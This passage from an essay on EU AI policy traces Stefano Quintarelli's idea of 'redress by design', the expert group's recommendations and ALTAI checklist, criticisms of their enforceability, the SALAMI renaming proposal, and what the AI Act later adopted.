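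Both mechanisms are necessary. A system that meets a 2% error target can still wrong 20,000 people in every million decisions, and the authority would have no reason to intervene. Redress reaches only those who know that a decision was wrong and object to it. The authors do not explain how the authority would find errors that nobody complains about, which would require it to check a sample of decisions independently.

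The paper is harder to follow on weapons. It states early on that AI must in no way replace human judgement in weapon systems, and it refers to a ban on making and using lethal autonomous weapons. It then sets conditions for autonomous systems designed to do physical damage. Their purpose must be defensive, a human must give final approval, and the operator must be able to understand and predict what the system does. The designers must make it possible to trace who was responsible, and the operators need training and a professional code. The two positions are compatible if the ban covers weapons that kill without human approval and the conditions cover the rest, but the paper does not say this. The expert group's June recommendation was vaguer. ALLAI lists it as a recommendation to monitor and restrict the development of automated lethal weapons.

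### The same wording in two texts

The authority proposed in the paper closely resembles the institution proposed in the Recommendations. The expert group wanted a body to oversee "politically defined system-wide targets" for applications with a significant impact, while the Italian authors wanted one to secure the system-level objectives that policymakers set for classes of AI applications, judged by their effects on individuals and social organisations. The two groups are unlikely to have arrived at this formula independently.

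The likeness does not establish that Quintarelli wrote the group's version. The group published collectively, the Italian paper has five authors, and Francesca Rossi, another member of the expert group, reviewed the manuscript. It is also unclear which text came first. The paper lists the April guidelines among its sources but not the Recommendations, which suggests that its authors had finished by late June or simply did not use the Recommendations.

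The group defined "redress by design" in 2020, in the glossary of its final assessment list, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. The definition follows the Italian one almost phrase by phrase, including the mention of wrong decisions by a "perfectly functioning" system. Again, the similar wording doesn't establish who brought the term into the group.

Others have used "redress by design" more loosely. After Quintarelli (2019) shared his post *Reinforcing human centrality in AI through "Prediction Poisoning"* on the Nexa list in November, a subscriber took the term to mean designing a system to minimise risks instead of accepting them as inevitable. The Italian authors start from the premise that some errors are inevitable. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (2023) defines redress by design as building in ways to detect, manage and rectify errors,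 and lists incident reporting as a way to measure it. That is close, but it omits the main point, which is that even a flawless system makes errors. A company that waits for incidents will look for malfunctions, but the woman's lawful video was blocked without one.

Pi and Proctor (2025) raise the same underlying complaint in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*. They find that AI regulation still concentrates on preventing harm and needs effective redress alongside it.

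### The dispute over enforcement

As in April, a member of the group criticised the document on the day it came out. Fanny Hidvegi, European policy manager at Access Now, said in the organisation's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that Europe needed "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms" rather than more uptake of AI across all sectors. Access Now welcomed the proposed ban on scoring and the call for stronger limits on biometrics. Its main objection was that the group's overriding aim was to spread AI as widely and quickly as possible. Tesio had disliked the same thing about the December draft. The Verge summed up the criticism in a subheading as "lacking enforceability".

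Quintarelli replied to that phrase on the Nexa list on 28 June. He quoted the passage about the new institution and its two missions, and added that this was the same path as the European Data Protection Supervisor's, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. He also complained that Hidvegi, like Metzinger before her, had signed the document without a dissenting opinion and then criticised it elsewhere.

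The passage shows that the group had thought about enforcement. A body that oversees targets goes further than the April guidelines, which left companies to check themselves. But the group only asked the EU to "consider" creating it, and neither of the missions Quintarelli quoted includes the power to fine a company or take a system off the market. The comparison with the Supervisor does not help much, because national authorities, not the Supervisor, enforce data protection law against private companies. He could have made a stronger case by citing the compulsory assessments or the ban on scoring, which courts could apply once they were law.

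Part of the criticism was unfair to the group. Under the terms of its appointment, its advice was not binding, so only the EU's legislators could make any of it enforceable. Access Now acknowledged this when it called on the new Commission to turn the proposals into concrete policies. But the group needed no powers to meet Hidvegi's demand for clarity. It brought back the idea of red lines, after dropping the words in April, but mostly as something to define later in dialogue with stakeholders. It could have stated whether a ban on scoring applies to insurers. Quintarelli's reply does not mention red lines or safeguards, or answer the objection about uptake.

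Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, published a broader critique in January 2020. In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, Veale (2020) finds "significant deficits" in how the group framed the problem and in whose expertise it represented. He also argues that the group failed to acknowledge the power and infrastructure behind the modern information economy, and the optimisation practices that go with them.

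Quintarelli's institution would address only a small part of this problem. A social media company that tunes its feed to keep people watching may predict accurately what will hold their attention. An authority that counts wrong predictions would then find nothing to correct, however much harm the feed does. The politicians could set a different target, such as a limit on how far the feed may amplify hostile material, but they would need access to the company's data and systems to check compliance, and the quoted missions don't mention such access.

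The group had given power some attention by recommending that competition authorities consider a company's data when they assess its market power, which is at least a start on Veale's objection. Quintarelli and colleagues went further in the Italian paper, writing that companies profit from amplifying divisions because angry users stay longer, and that some could use their stores of data to shut out competitors. They saw the problem Veale describes, but the authority they proposed would mainly have measured errors.

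## The assessment list, the name "AI" and Quintarelli's later judgment, November 2019 to 2026

On 24 November 2019, a week before the public trial of the assessment list closed, Quintarelli proposed on the Nexa list that people forget the term "AI". He linked to a new post on his blog that suggested replacing it with "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI. He was still a member of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence at the time.

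### The case for SALAMI

Quintarelli wanted to avoid the "implicit bias" in the name "AI", according to the philosopher David Gunkel. People know intelligence mainly from other people, who are also conscious and have feelings, so the word leads them to expect the same of a machine. Quintarelli replaced "AI" with "SALAMI" in questions people were asking, and Creative Good's *Let's call AI something else* (2025) quotes three of them: will SALAMI develop some form of consciousness, will it have emotions, and "Can you possibly fall in love with a SALAMI?"

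Both names refer to the same software, so if a question sounds sensible with "AI" and absurd with "SALAMI", the name must account for some of the difference. But almost any question sounds absurd when it mentions a sausage, so the substitution can't distinguish bad questions from good ones. The answer to "Can a SALAMI refuse me a mortgage?" is yes, yet the question sounds as silly as the one about love.

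Quintarelli had made a more sober point in June, after another subscriber, Giuseppe Attardi, remarked that 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) was about the number of synapses in a bee's brain. Quintarelli (2019) answered that a single biological neuron is an analogue "computer", and that the cortex does more than pass signals forwards and corrections backwards, which is what an artificial network does in training. He added that nobody had solid hypotheses about how deeper parts of the brain contribute to forming thoughts. These are good reasons not to compare a model with a brain by counting parameters and synapses, but they are weak evidence about what a machine that works quite differently from a brain might be able to do.

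Angelo Raffaele Meo replied to the SALAMI post on the list with one word of agreement. The next day Giacomo (2019), presumably Giacomo Tesio, also agreed but offered two corrections. He thought "learning" was still too anthropomorphic, and he objected to "algorithms" because, he said, people actually run software, bugs included. He suggested keeping the acronym but having it stand for "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences".

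The English is clumsy, but the correction improves on the original. "Learning algorithms" suggests that the system will eventually get it right, whereas "likely approximations" allows for the wrong decisions that even a flawless classifier makes, the central concern of the Italian paper Quintarelli supervised the same year. The correction also mentions bugs, which the paper had set aside. Real systems also fail because of coding mistakes, and a person wrongly refused a service can't tell which kind of error caused the refusal.

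People had already discussed renaming the field. In April De Martin had posted an article by Jeffrey Bigham, who wondered whether the hype would go away if people said "statistical pattern recognition" instead. Giacomo (2019) had replied that "statistical function guess" would be more precise and that he would suggest it to Bigham. Precise names like these have not caught on, but people at least remember SALAMI.

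Quintarelli had just proposed abolishing the term "AI", but he did not insist that others avoid it. In February 2020, in the Nexa thread *Infodemia ed Ai* (2020), Attardi wrote that a method under discussion could not in any case be called AI. Quintarelli found this a very sharp statement and asked him why. He seems to have been more interested in what people meant by the term than in reducing its use.

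### What became of the name

The name reached a much larger audience in 2023 through the American linguist Emily Bender. She is best known for calling large language models "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together by probability without reference to what they mean. In *You Are Not a Parrot*, a profile for *New York* magazine, Weil (2023) reported that Bender was particularly fond of SALAMI and credited it to an unnamed "former member of the Italian Parliament". Eight days later the writer Cory Doctorow used the name on his blog, and the novelist James Enge repeated it from Doctorow's post in *Is this SALAMI Intelligent?*, again without naming Quintarelli.

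Weil gave her own examples of what people would then have to ask: whether this SALAMI is intelligent, whether it can write a novel, and whether it deserves human rights. People can find out whether a program can write a novel by having it try and reading the result, and language models have since produced plenty of book-length fiction, good or bad. The question of rights depends on moral arguments, and a funny name doesn't provide or refute any.

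In their book *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna recommend replacing "AI" with "a ridiculous phrase". Creative Good quotes them listing SALAMI beside "mathy maths" and "a racist pile of linear algebra". They also change "Systematic" in the acronym to "Systemic". Quintarelli had offered the name as a way to think more clearly about a technology on which he was advising the European Commission, whereas Bender and Hanna use it against an industry they consider a con.

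Bender's more recent work also contains an argument that counts against the name SALAMI. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech or match photographs of faces, and she thinks that grouping these together lets salespeople use the prestige of one to sell another. If she is right, renaming the group does not help much. A buyer who hears that SALAMI can predict the shapes of proteins may still assume that SALAMI can pick good job applicants. Bender's argument implies that the buyer should ask for the name of the particular system and the evidence that it works.

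Her argument also has a weak point where she writes that these are all separate systems, each built for its purpose. That is true of the protein program and the face matcher, but a single language model now translates, writes software and proves theorems. A general word for such models is useful, whatever one thinks of the word "intelligence".

Gunkel, by contrast, finds SALAMI too narrow. He writes that it fits machine learning but not symbolic systems, which reason from hand-written rules, or hybrids of the two. He would rather revive "cybernetics", Norbert Wiener's 1948 word for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His objection to the first half of Quintarelli's phrase is fair, but it is less fair to the second half, since a program that applies hand-written rules to a case does make "machine inferences". The breadth of the term matters a good deal to legislators,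 because an agency could escape a law that covered only learning systems by writing its rules by hand, even though the person it refused would be no better off.

In some Italian academic circles, the name has become almost an ordinary noun. *Salami* is already a plural in Italian, so it takes an article easily. In *Uomini, dati e SALAMI*, slides for a meeting in Milan, the philosopher Maria Chiara Pievatolo (2024) argues that "i SALAMI" magnify the biases in how universities evaluate research instead of correcting them, because they reward whatever is already fashionable and rest on data nobody can inspect. She also wants young people to free themselves from magical thinking before they deal with such systems. She uses the word seriously, which probably helps it survive, because a term that works only as a joke doesn't last long.

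### The assessment list of July 2020

While the name was first circulating, the expert group was finishing its checklist. The European Commission had extended the group's mandate by a year after the AI Alliance Assembly of June 2019, partly to test the guidelines in practice. More than 350 participants took part. In July 2020, at the end of its mandate, the group presented the final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), together with a paper on applying its recommendations in the public sector, in healthcare, and in manufacturing and the Internet of Things.

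The final list keeps the seven requirements of the Ethics Guidelines. The group rewrote the questions, added a glossary, and advised organisations to examine a system's effects on fundamental rights before starting the list. The list came out as a PDF and a prototype web tool, and is meant for those who develop a system or put it to use. People from different parts of an organisation, such as engineers, lawyers and the staff who will work with the system, answer the questions together. The tool then shows how the system does on each requirement and recommends improvements.

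The questions on accountability show what this involves. BioDiritto's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* sums up the requirement as auditability, risk management and access to redress. Suppose a city's housing office has bought a system that flags applications for rent support as possibly fraudulent.

Under auditability, the office has to say whether independent outsiders could audit the system. An audit is possible only if someone has recorded where the training data came from and what the system did with each application. The office may find that its supplier holds these records and that the contract gives nobody else access, and it is better to find this out before signing.

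Under risk management, the group asks, among other things, whether people outside the team, including those assessed by the system, have a way to report a suspected bias. For example, an applicant who notices that everyone in her building has received the same letter would need somewhere to write and an official obliged to look into it.

The last question is whether redress by design is in place for systems that can harm individuals. The office's appeals form doesn't meet the definition in the group's own glossary, because it does nothing to find wrong decisions that nobody contests. To find them, the office might, for instance, have an official examine a random sample of flagged applications from scratch every month. But no one compels the office to apply the glossary's definition, so it could answer yes on the basis of the form alone.

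Bender cites four reasons the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave in 1996 for why computers make responsibility hard to trace. Many people work on any system, software licences disclaim liability, people accept bugs as normal, and the computer is the easiest thing to blame. The list's accountability questions deal reasonably well with the first, because a housing office has to establish who did what. They help less with the licences, because the office can learn that its supplier accepts no liability but gains no power to change the terms.

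The larger weakness is that the organisation assesses itself. A scrupulous office that admits it has no sampling and no audit will get a worse result than a careless one that ticks every box. This matters little if the office only wants to find its own gaps, for which the tool is well suited, but it matters a lot if the office shows the result to the public as proof that its system is trustworthy.

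The European Commission credits the assessment list to the group as a whole, so its account doesn't show what Quintarelli contributed. The question on redress by design comes closest to showing his influence, though Francesca Rossi and others in the group also knew the idea.

### From the group's documents to the AI Act

The European Commission calls the group's work "central" to its approach to AI, and wrote that the idea of trustworthiness and the seven requirements were guiding its next legislative steps, but it has reason to speak well of experts it appointed. Nine days after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two of its senior officials explained the law in an article for the Italian site Agenda Digitale without mentioning the group (Sioli and Viola, 2021, in *European Commission*). The Act adopted in 2024 is better evidence of the group's influence, because in its preamble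 the legislators name the 2019 guidelines and go through all seven requirements, which they describe as non-binding.

For high-risk systems, several of the seven requirements have become binding in another form. Providers must manage data quality, check their data for bias, keep records, give users adequate information, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate and robust. According to Sioli and Viola, fewer than 10% of current AI applications would fall under such rules. Environmental well-being has stayed mostly voluntary, and companies can include it in codes of conduct. The guidelines as a whole have also stayed mostly voluntary for the great majority of systems.

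Two of the group's June 2019 recommendations are easy to recognise in the Act. People must be told that they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. The ban on social scoring, which the Commission had proposed only for public authorities, also covers private companies in the final text, which is closer to what the group had asked for. Many others were campaigning for the same things, so the group can't claim sole credit for either.

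The outcome on surveillance is more mixed. The Commission proposed banning police from using real-time facial recognition in public, with exceptions for serious crimes. Sioli and Viola described this as a balance between those who wanted more of this technology for security and the civil rights groups that wanted none. They rejected the complaint that the proposal failed to prohibit mass surveillance, arguing that data protection law and many constitutions already do. The proposal at least states the purposes of its exceptions, making it more specific than the group's warning about "extreme levels". The Act excludes military systems, so it has no counterpart to the group's paragraph on autonomous weapons, which Quintarelli had cited as proof of the group's independence.

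The ideas closest to Quintarelli's own were the least reflected in the Act. It gives people a right to complain to an authority and, for some high-risk decisions, a right to an explanation, but a person must already suspect that something is wrong to use either right. Designers have no general duty to plan for the errors a system makes when it works as intended, and no authority oversees politically defined targets for how many such errors society will accept.

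The Act also relies on self-assessment more than Sioli and Viola suggested when they wrote of "third party control". For most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit and public benefits, the provider checks its own system against the rules. Outside bodies mainly check certain biometric systems and products that already needed such a check. Unlike ALTAI, the group's checklist, the Act requires the provider to keep documentation that the authorities can demand, and a false answer can lead to a fine.

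Some lawyers think the law as a whole falls short of its reputation. Pelino (2024), in *Fiducia nelle istituzioni*, doubts that it is as human-centred as the EU's institutions maintain and considers it a step backwards in some respects.

The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. For AI in products covered by existing safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028. In the meantime, the housing office and its supplier can still treat the questions about audits, bias and oversight as optional, but they remain subject to data protection law.
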